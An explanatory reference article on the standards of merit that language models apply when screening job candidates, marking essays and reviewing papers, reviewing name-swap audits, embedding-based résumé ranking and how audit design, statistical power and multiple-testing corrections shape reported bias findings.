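# Standards of merit that language models apply in hiring, grading and peer review

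## What a standard of merit is and where language models apply one

A standard of merit is the set of qualities that raise or lower a judgment of a candidate or a piece of work, and the weight each quality carries. Employers apply one when they shortlist applicants, teachers when they mark essays, and journals and conferences when they choose papers. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text on request, now do part of this work in all three settings. Their scores follow some standard whether or not anyone has written it down. A standard is tacit if it shows in the pattern of judgments but appears in neither the instructions nor the rubric (a written list of criteria, usually with a description of each score level).

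A single score reveals little about the standard behind it. Marie, a fictitious web developer near Paris, comes from *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the freelance marketplace Malt had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 such profiles against 16 project briefs. She has one year's experience, a master's degree, one completed project with a five-star review and a rate of €450 a day. The client offers €400, prefers five years' experience and wants Node.js, a programming tool; Marie lists a closely related one. Suppose that a model gives Marie 5 out of 10, a pupil's essay in favour of a car-free town centre 4 out of 6, and a conference paper on a faster way to schedule trains 6 out of 10 (the essay, the paper and all three scores are invented for this illustration). Marie may have lost points for her short experience, her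 price or her first name. The essay's score could reflect its argument or its length, and the paper's score could reflect its experiments or the university printed under the title.

### The four parts of a standard

The criteria are the qualities that count, and their weights are how much the score changes when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. In the Malt study, experience below the client's requirement lowered a profile's score by 2.25 points out of 10, while a skill close to the required one lowered it by 0.3. For Marie, the first therefore has about seven times the weight of the second.

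The threshold is the score at which a candidate passes. Often the institution sets it, not the model. Marie's score of 5 doesn't determine whether she gets an interview until somebody chooses to interview everyone above 6, or the ten highest scorers.

The last part is the range of the scale that a judge actually uses. Gemini's scores ran from 3 to 9, with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so a 5 from that model is poor rather than middling. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the lack of low scores to their study design, in which every profile was at least minimally relevant, and the lack of 10s to the model's conservative scoring.

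People who compare a model with a human judge easily confuse these parts. Suppose a teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives the same essays 3, 4, 5 and 6. They rank the essays identically, and their marks have a correlation of 1, but with a pass mark of 4 the teacher passes two essays and the model passes three. Two judges can also pass exactly the same people while rewarding different qualities, if those qualities tend to occur together.

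### A notation for the tests

One line of notation is enough to describe every test in this reference:

score = f(S, P, C, A, I)

- S is substance: what the candidate has done, or what the essay argues and the paper shows.
- P is presentation: length, wording, layout, the confidence of the tone.
- C stands for identity cues, such as a name, a university or signs of a first language.
- A is authorship: whether a person, the scoring model itself or another model wrote the text.
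- I is the instrument, the form in which someone asks for the judgment (a yes or no, a rating, a ranking), along with the prompt and any rubric.

The letter f stands for the whole pattern that connects these inputs to the score, and each model has its own. A test changes one input, holds the other four fixed and records what happens to the score. If S₀ is a profile with the required five years of experience and S₁ the same profile with one year, then the weight of that shortfall is

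f(S₁, P, C, A, I) − f(S₀, P, C, A, I),

which the Malt study estimates at −2.25. Swapping the name on a résumé changes C. Padding an essay without adding an argument changes P.

Real documents can be hard to divide this way. Grammar is part of the substance in a language exam but part of the presentation in a physics paper. A machine rewrite changes authorship (A) and nearly always presentation (P) too, so a tester who wants to measure the effect of authorship alone has to match the style. A university's name is an identity cue, but an employer may also treat it as evidence of training. Drawing these lines is partly a decision about what ought to count, so two testers can draw them differently and report different results from the same scores.

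### Why human standards are tacit and contested

People who judge merit for a living rarely have a complete written standard either. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of panels that award research fellowships and grants in the humanities and social sciences, and sat in on their deliberations, for her book *How Professors Think* (2009), excerpted in HuffPost's *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*. The funders supplied formal criteria such as originality, significance and feasibility. Panelists added less tangible ones, such as elegance, and academics disagreed sharply over how much weight to give each criterion.

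Panelists all accepted originality as a standard but meant different things by it. Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004) sorted panelists' remarks about originality and found that social scientists most often meant a new method. Historians and humanists leaned towards a new approach to the material, which made up 43% of historians' mentions and 33% of humanists', compared with 18% of social scientists'. Panelists also often took originality as a sign of the researcher's authenticity and integrity, so they were judging the person as much as the proposal.

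Lamont found that evaluators often define excellence as what speaks most to them, which is often close to "what is most like me." She does not conclude that the awards are arbitrary, because panelists defer to colleagues from the relevant discipline, correct one another as they go and see setting aside their own taste as a matter of self-respect. A model that scores a proposal alone has no other panelists to correct it.

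For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and spent nine months inside the recruiting department of one firm. More than half of the evaluators ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. The firms required evaluators to assess fit but let them decide what it consisted of, and most looked for candidates who resembled the firm's existing staff, or themselves, in hobbies, background and manner.

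Rivera showed some of them mock résumés. One belonged to "Blake", who had good grades, relevant work experience and an interest in lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a law firm that thought of itself as scrappy rejected him because of those sports. A manager at a more patrician investment bank picked him and cited the lacrosse. Both read the same résumé, so only f differed. Rivera varied several features of the résumés at once and used them to start conversations, so Blake's case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect is. Her firms were also unusual because nearly all their applicants came from prestigious universities and differed little on paper, so hobbies could have more influence on the decision.

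The firms had written down the criterion, but the standard stayed tacit. Prompts leave the same kind of gap. Hoffmann and colleagues' prompt cast Gemini as an expert in matching freelancers with projects and asked for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, with a justification of at most two sentences. The client's brief listed requirements, but neither the brief nor the prompt specified how many points to deduct for a missing year of experience, or whether to deduct more for that than for a missing skill. Both weightings are implicit in Gemini's scores.

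### Three reference standards

Testers have to compare a model's judgments with a reference standard to call them right or wrong, and they use three kinds. A written rubric shows whether the model did what the institution asked. A community's own judgments (the marks teachers gave, the candidates recruiters chose) show whether the model judges as those people do. Later outcomes, such as job performance or a paper's influence, show whether the people and work the model scored highly turned out well.

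A model can match a community's judgments and still predict outcomes poorly. One that reproduced the choices of Rivera's firms would match their judgments perfectly, including their taste for lacrosse. It might do poorly against outcomes, since the evaluators thought that similar colleagues made long weeks more enjoyable but not necessarily more productive. Different outcomes can also favour different candidates. The firms justified fit mainly as a way to keep staff from leaving, and the candidate who would stay longest may not be the one who would do the best work. Lamont similarly distinguishes asking whether fellowship winners live up to their promise, the usual question in evaluations of such programmes, from asking how panels decide what is worthy. An accuracy figure for a model therefore means little unless it is reported with the judgments or outcome it was measured against.

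Comparing a model with a community is most informative when it covers the weights behind decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues propose having recruiters rate the same synthetic profiles, knowing them to be synthetic. The recruiters would then receive recommendations of real candidates based on the preferences they had expressed, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. The paper reports no human results, so it does not show whether a recruiter would also take 2.25 points off Marie.

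### Where a model's standard may come from

A language model is first trained to predict text, which very probably includes job advertisements, career advice, graded essays and reviews of papers. The model can learn to associate certain phrases with praise without anyone choosing those associations. Developers then have people compare answers and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. A preference for fluent or encouraging answers could plausibly carry over into how the model marks work.

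*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated peer review, reports that models working from a prompt alone tend to give overly positive and generic feedback. This is some indirect evidence that the tendency comes from preference training, but it does not establish that. The survey also describes systems built to change the standard. OpenReviewer is a small Llama model trained further on 79,000 expert reviews, and Remor's developers used a reward for criticism, relevance and actionable suggestions. In CycleResearcher, a model trained to imitate human review scores supplies the reward for a second model that writes papers, so whatever standard the reviewer model absorbed also shapes the papers.

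The prompt is the source that an outside tester can vary most easily. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank profiles in groups of three instead of scoring them one at a time, skill became by far the most heavily weighted attribute. Experience and reputation on the platform lost weight, while names, education and the prestige of past employers gained it. This part of the study is preliminary, and the appendix prints the same wording for the ranking and scoring prompts, so a reader cannot check exactly what the model received. If the result holds, a claim about Gemini's weights is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt used to measure them.

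### How widely institutions use models

The most careful recent figures on hiring show modest use of AI. SHRM, an American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in HR, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and many of the recruiting uses are routine, such as extracting data from résumés or scheduling interviews. SHRM did not weight the sample, and gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. *AI in HR* (2025), also from SHRM, put use in HR tasks at 43%, up from 26% in 2024, but that was a different survey, so the lower December figure isn't evidence of a decline.

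Surveys with more direct questions about screening come from companies with an interest in the market. In Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, 39% of participating North American employers reported using AI to screen, match or rank applications, against 27% in the Asia-Pacific region and 19% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Resume Genius (2026) surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members. It reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment, and gives a figure of 58% for résumé screening. Part of the gap between these figures and SHRM's 27% may come from counting individual managers instead of organisations. None of these surveys isolates language models. The Malt study is better evidence of their use, because its researchers chose Gemini 2.0 Flash partly on the grounds that their platform already used it.

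In TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, an average of 36% of teachers across OECD member countries had used AI in their work as of 2024. The OECD later reported that about a quarter of the teachers who used AI did so to assess or mark students' work. That is roughly 9% of all teachers. National figures vary widely. In France, 14% of teachers used AI and 24% of those marked with it, which is about 3% of all teachers there. In Uzbekistan, 85% of the teachers who used AI marked with it. The OECD thinks use has probably grown since the survey. Researchers also use models to review papers, and a growing number of American states regulate AI in employment.

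### Whether a regularity in scores is a standard

One fair objection is that a pattern in a model's outputs is not a standard the model holds. Someone who holds a standard can usually state it, notice when she has departed from it and correct herself, as Lamont's panelists do in front of one another. A model may do none of this, and its scores could come from associations between words that nobody would call a view of merit.

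Hoffmann and colleagues found that a simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. A more flexible statistical method that allows attributes to interact raised this only to 93%. They conclude that the model behaves "as if" it applied a weighted sum, but don't claim that it computes one. The distinction makes no difference to an applicant, who loses the same points either way. A test does require the pattern to be stable, and in this study it was. When the researchers scored every pair of profile and brief three times, the score varied for only 2.48% of pairs, by one point at most.

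The objection keeps some force when people generalise a result from one setting to another. We expect a person with a standard to apply it to the next case, but a mere regularity may not hold there. Among web developers like Marie, a female name made no significant difference to the average score. When the same team repeated the experiment with writers of search-optimised web copy, profiles with female names scored significantly lower on average. Anyone reporting a finding about a model's standard therefore needs to specify the model, the prompt and the kind of candidate or work tested.

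## Swapping names on identical résumés

A paired audit is the most direct way to test whether a different first name would have changed Marie's score. Researchers submit her profile twice, under two names, and compare the results. Only the identity cue, C, changes, so a consistent difference between two groups of names can only come from the names. Economists developed the method to test human employers, and researchers who test models have copied it, sometimes along with the lists of names.

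### The procedure

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put fourteen language models through such an audit. They proceeded as follows.

1. They chose 6,006 postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, sampled so that the mix of employers matched an earlier experiment on human recruiters.
2. For each posting they built four pairs of twin profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. Twins had the same schooling, grades, past employers, job titles, age and gender.
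3. They gave one twin a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, drawn at random from lists that earlier experimenters had compiled. To test gender, they made a male and a female version of each profile, which produced 48,048 male–female pairs.
4. They asked for a decision. The prompt cast the model as an HR hiring manager and told it to answer "yes" or "no" to advancing the candidate to a phone screen. Each profile went in alone, so the model never saw the twins side by side.
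5. They counted the pairs in which the two answers differed.

The experiment works only if readers infer the intended trait from each name, so the tester has to show that they do. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common among babies of one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would assume. They excluded Maurice and Jerome because many people do not perceive these names as Black, even though they are distinctive in the birth records. Names can also suggest social class, so they compared each first name's callback rate with the typical education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship.

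Models are easier to test than employers in that the tester can use résumés that are identical except for the name. A model that receives each version in a separate request has no record of the other. An employer would probably notice the duplication, so Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names at random to résumés that differed, and relied on a large sample to even out the differences.

### What human employers did

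Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés. One résumé in each pair had a Black name and the other a White name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight additional years of experience. Most employers called no applicants back. Of the 157 who treated the two groups differently, 111 favoured the White names and 46 the Black ones.

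The name also changed how much a good résumé helped. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise that could be due to chance. The average gap in callbacks doesn't show whether an identity cue such as a name changes how much qualifications count.

Gao and colleagues modeled their experiment on a much larger one. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sent four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black names.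 The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women. But companies differed widely (the standard deviation between them was 2.7 points). Some favoured men and others favoured women, so a good deal of discrimination can cancel out in the average.

### The arithmetic for one model

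The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023. It gave both twins the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it answered "yes" only for the White name, and in 443 only for the Black name. Pairs with the same answer add equally to both groups' totals and cancel out, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

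McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, shows whether chance could plausibly produce so uneven a split. If the race that a name signals made no difference, each of the 1,396 differing pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value above 10.83 only 0.1% of the time, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain 185.6. For Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, with 926 pairs favouring the White name and 1,016 favouring the Black name, the value is about 4.1, just above the 5% threshold.

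The test treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each posting, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo was 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They describe this 2.12-point gap as larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' headline figure for the human gap is 2.1, which nearly equals the model's. But GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" to 91% of profiles, while the employers contacted 24%. Because the model rejected so few people, its gap means that it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than their White-named twins (roughly 10% against 8%). Comparing two screeners' gaps therefore requires their callback rates as well.

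### The results for all the models

The table gives the main figures from Gao and colleagues. A plus sign means the model favoured White names or men, and a minus sign means it favoured Black names or women. Italics mark gaps whose 95% interval includes zero. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of Black–White pairs in which the two résumés got different answers.

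| Model | Release | "Yes" rate, race test | Pairs that differed | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 9.5% | *−0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 3.8% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 15.2% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 3.7% | *−0.16* | −0.53 |
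| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 8.1% | −0.37 | *−0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 11.7% | *−0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 9.2% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 4.1% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 6.9% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 5.6% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 7.4% | *−0.14* | *+0.11* |
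| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 5.9% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Of the models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured White names. With fourteen tests, one or two are fairly likely to cross the 5% significance threshold by chance. After a correction for this, the gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant, which leaves seven clear reversals. On gender, ten of the twelve later models favoured women and two showed no gap. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest difference, with a "yes" for about 28% of the female profiles and 22% of the male ones.

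### How far the reversal can be trusted

The claim that bias reversed between generations of models rests on one 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It was also the most lenient of the fourteen, so age is not the only difference between it and the later models. Several other 2023 models would have to show the same gap before anyone could attribute it to when the models were released.

The test was also narrower than real screening. The models answered in one word, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 family the researchers switched off the reasoning that these models can do before answering. Employers may well use reasoning and longer answers, and the form of the question can change the result of an audit. The prompt gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the posting date, but didn't describe the work or its requirements. The models therefore had little to judge a candidate against, which may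 have given the name more influence on their answers.

GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" for 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the gender profiles were an extension of the same set. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and for most of the other models the two rates are nearly the same. Something other than the names may have changed between GPT-oss-120b's two runs, so its small gaps are less informative.

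Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers adjust its behaviour, partly to remove bias. In their account, the 2023 model reproduced the pattern in its training text, later developers overcorrected, and the newest models are moving towards neutrality. They illustrate this with three of the four OpenAI models in the study: GPT-3.5-turbo (+2.12), GPT-4o-mini (−0.61) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.14). They leave out GPT-oss-120b, which showed no clear gap (−0.16). GLM-5.1, the most recent model in the study, doesn't fit the sequence because it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

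The researchers did not test the explanation. A direct test would run the same audit on one model before and after post-training, which is possible when developers publish both versions. As support for the explanation, they report that race and gender gaps go together across models, as they would if one adjustment had shifted both. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.3 with GPT-3.5-turbo included and about −0.07 without it, so among the later models a larger gap on race did not go with a larger gap on gender. Another possibility, which they also did not test, is that newer models learned about the famous name experiments from their training text, since Gao and colleagues took their names from the published lists.

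Averages also hide variation in the models' decisions, as they did with Kline and colleagues' companies. Changing the name on a profile changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in more than one pair in nine, but the changes went almost equally in both directions (1,382 against 1,421), so the gap was near zero. The model may have reacted to particular names, or it may have been inconsistent about borderline candidates. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, but hosted models can still vary slightly between identical requests. The study has no controls to separate these causes. A tester could add them by submitting some profiles twice unchanged, and others under two names from the same group. If two White names produce different answers as often as a White and a Black name do, race isn't what changes the individual decisions.

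A race gap averaged over men and women can mislead in a similar way, because a penalty for Black men and a preference for Black women can cancel out. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the An et al. (2025) team describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, even when qualifications were identical. Gao and colleagues' tables do not give the race gap separately for each gender, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this pattern.

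### Systems that rank by text similarity

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an earlier and much-cited paper, found a strong preference in the other direction, for White names, but it tested a different kind of system, based on embedding models. An embedding model turns a document into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. To screen résumés, the system compares the list for each résumé with the list for the job description. It measures how closely the two point in the same direction (their cosine similarity) and ranks the closest résumés first. It doesn't produce a "yes" or a reason. Every word in a résumé, including the name, can change the numbers.

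Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 real résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used three embedding models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B. For each job, they took the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and checked whether one group of names was overrepresented. Three models and nine occupations made 27 tests. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were overrepresented in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. In comparisons of White men with Black men, White names were overrepresented in every test. These percentages are shares of tests, not of selected résumés.

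In Wilson and Caliskan's main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black male names in a large collection of text, to mirror the relative size of the two populations. When they repeated the race test with White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names led in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. At least part of the original preference for White names therefore seems to have come from how common the names were. Applicants with uncommon names could still be at a disadvantage, but an auditor who picks names by race without checking their frequency may be measuring the effect of frequency rather than race.

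When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. A name makes up more of a short document, so it probably has more influence on the results.

Comparing the 2024 result with Gao and colleagues' table doesn't show that bias against Black applicants has since disappeared, because the two studies tested different kinds of model. A generative model such as GPT-5.4-mini writes answers to questions, and post-training works directly on those answers. An embedding model only assigns each text a position, and its further training rewards it for placing related documents close together. A company can use both, first reducing thousands of applications to a few hundred with a similarity search, then assessing those with a generative model. An audit of only the second stage would miss applicants who had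 already been rejected in the first.

### Ratings of real teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested generative models on applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They obtained the applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and two genders, changing names, pronouns and titles throughout. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. The models read the résumé and interview transcript, summarized the candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

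To check that the models picked up the signals, the researchers also asked each model to state the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers had intended. Some weaker models gave no usable answer.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) draws on eleven models, up from eight in the preprint. Women received slightly higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received slightly higher ratings than White ones. According to the published article's supplemental material, these differences would change the share of a group that an employer hires by a few percentage points, with the largest change if the employer hired only candidates with the top rating. Particular names had little effect beyond the race and gender they signalled.

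Gaebler and colleagues varied the task for one model, GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, left out the summary, removed the interviews, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia and told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. The direction of the differences stayed the same in every variation. They also suspect post-training as the cause, and likewise present this only as a hypothesis.

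Gaebler and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 is the opposite of Gao and colleagues'. The model version may explain the difference, since Gaebler and colleagues used a January 2024 release, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But the two teams also used different jobs, materials and questions, which could also explain it. The claim that GPT-3.5 favours White applicants is too broad until someone runs both versions through both tests.

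### What a null result proves

If a vendor reports a well-run paired audit with no gap, the result supports the claim that, for the jobs, prompt and model version tested, changing the name from one group to another did not change the success rate on average. With enough pairs, that is worth knowing, and it answers a question that applicants reasonably ask.

A model that ignores names could still treat the groups differently, because it could respond to a hobby, a job that mostly women hold or a turn of phrase. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups changed very little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. Some of those differences may reflect real differences in qualifications. A name swap can't show which do, because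 the remaining material is the same in both versions of the résumé.

A null result also doesn't show which qualifications counted. The paired résumés list the same degree, employers and years of experience, so the weight a model gives these affects both equally and cancels out in the comparison. In Gao and colleagues' race test, neither Claude 3 Haiku nor GPT-5.4-mini showed a clear gap, yet Claude 3 Haiku advanced 25% of the profiles and GPT-5.4-mini advanced 78% of the same ones. Their standards plainly differed, and a tester has to vary the qualifications to find out how.

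## How the design of an audit changes its result

Audits of similar language models disagree. Most of the newer models in the fourteen-model audit slightly favoured Black names, while some other researchers find no dependable gap and others find gaps of more than ten percentage points. The studies test different models, but they also differ in the form of the question, the order of the candidates, the signal that identifies a group, the surrounding text and the outcome measured, and any of these choices can change the result.

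### Ratings, decisions and rankings

In an audit of charitable aid, Martin Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If this reversal were general, the choice between rating and ranking could explain much of the disagreement among audits. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested for the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and chose their main test before collecting data.

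One audit used 12 fictitious profiles in each field. Each profile appeared under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in sets of four, with ties allowed.

The models always tied the four profiles in a set when the profiles differed only in the race signalled by the name. They also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence of how they treat race in particular. When asked openly what such requests were for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from disguised sets, which mixed profiles of different quality and rotated the names among them. The models described only 2% of those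 as fairness tests.

The reversal did not appear. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than White names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the difference Lukk had found. Neither the rankings nor the yes-or-no decisions showed a clear difference. None of the 36 planned tests (four group comparisons in three fields with three instruments) was significant after correction for multiple testing.

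The paper's title overstates this result, since all three instruments led to the same conclusion. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, so a candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as the names, but not reliably more. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties where Lukk had required a strict order, and they suggest that part of the reversal he reported may come from forcing models to choose.

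### The smallest effect an audit can detect

A finding of no significant difference is informative only if the audit could have detected one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers often report the minimum detectable effect, which is the size they would detect 80% of the time. With the usual 5% threshold it is

minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

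Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings had a standard error of 0.023 points, so the smallest effect their test could reliably detect was about 0.064 points. Their hiring rankings had a standard error of 0.090 positions, which puts the smallest detectable effect at about 0.25 positions. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions, and Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test would probably have missed a penalty of that size.

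They then added 600 disguised hiring sets to the original 150. Under the same statistical model, this narrowed the 95% interval from ±0.112 positions to ±0.052, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size. The larger sample ruled out a difference of 0.067 positions between Black and White names in hiring. They disclose that they decided to add the sets after seeing the first result, and Lukk's penalty had fallen on Asian names rather than Black ones. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects remained 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could exist there undetected.

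A planted disparity is a more direct check. The tester builds in a difference of known size and sees whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings:

| Planted (positions) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but only the two larger estimates are distinguishable from zero, and the disputed effect is smaller than either. Planting a disparity in the results also tests only the analysis, not whether a model noticed the names or responded to qualifications. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint on résumé screening, therefore added a positive control, which confirmed that the models recognised real differences in candidate quality.

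Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from *AgentFairBench*, by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who reached a different conclusion. Morla and colleagues had four models score candidates from 0 to 100 and found a significant group effect in 4 of 34 tests, all in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest each time. The highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart, or roughly 0.06 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is close to the smallest difference that Vohra and Ravikiran could detect. The four effects were significant only after Morla and colleagues doubled their hiring profiles from 12, the number Vohra and Ravikiran used, to 24. Both studies are compatible with a small disadvantage for White men's names.

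Small effects also have to be compared with a model's own inconsistency. Claude Haiku returned the same score only 35% of the time when given an identical request twice. A spread across six groups should be compared with the spread across six repeated runs, because six random draws tend to lie further apart than two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.53σ for six draws and 1.13σ for two, a ratio of 2.25 without any bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between only two runs, and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

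### Correcting for many tests

With a 5% threshold, 36 tests of effects that don't exist will produce 1.8 significant results on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both of these teams used, limits the expected share of false findings among the results that researchers report as significant. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with

(k / number of tests) × 0.05.

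Researchers who run many tests can find the largest p-value that meets the limit for its rank, then count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. In Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test, Black names received 0.045 rating points more than White names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The corresponding p-value, about 0.002, would easily be significant in a single test. With 36 tests, though, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014, and the result was not significant after the correction.

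Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together. Morla and colleagues report four effects that survive correction, but six would survive under their original plan as written and three under a stricter correction. They changed the plan because it would have counted overlapping data twice, and they disclose all three numbers.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect, as well as false ones. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, made 1,386 comparisons between patients across 24 model configurations. About 69 of these would fall below the 5% threshold by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction. They don't conclude that the models treat all patients equally. An earlier part of their research could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions,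 which would matter a great deal to patients.

### Where a candidate appears in the prompt

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description with two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado tested each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time, across 70 professions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. All 22 significantly favoured women, and 21 significantly favoured the candidate listed first.

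The position effect is large enough to reverse the apparent gender effect. If the two effects add, a woman listed first would win about 50 + 6.9 + 13.5 = 70.4% of comparisons, and a woman listed second about 50 + 6.9 − 13.5 = 43.4%. An auditor who always listed the woman second would therefore report a preference for men. Rozado avoided this by testing each gender in both positions.

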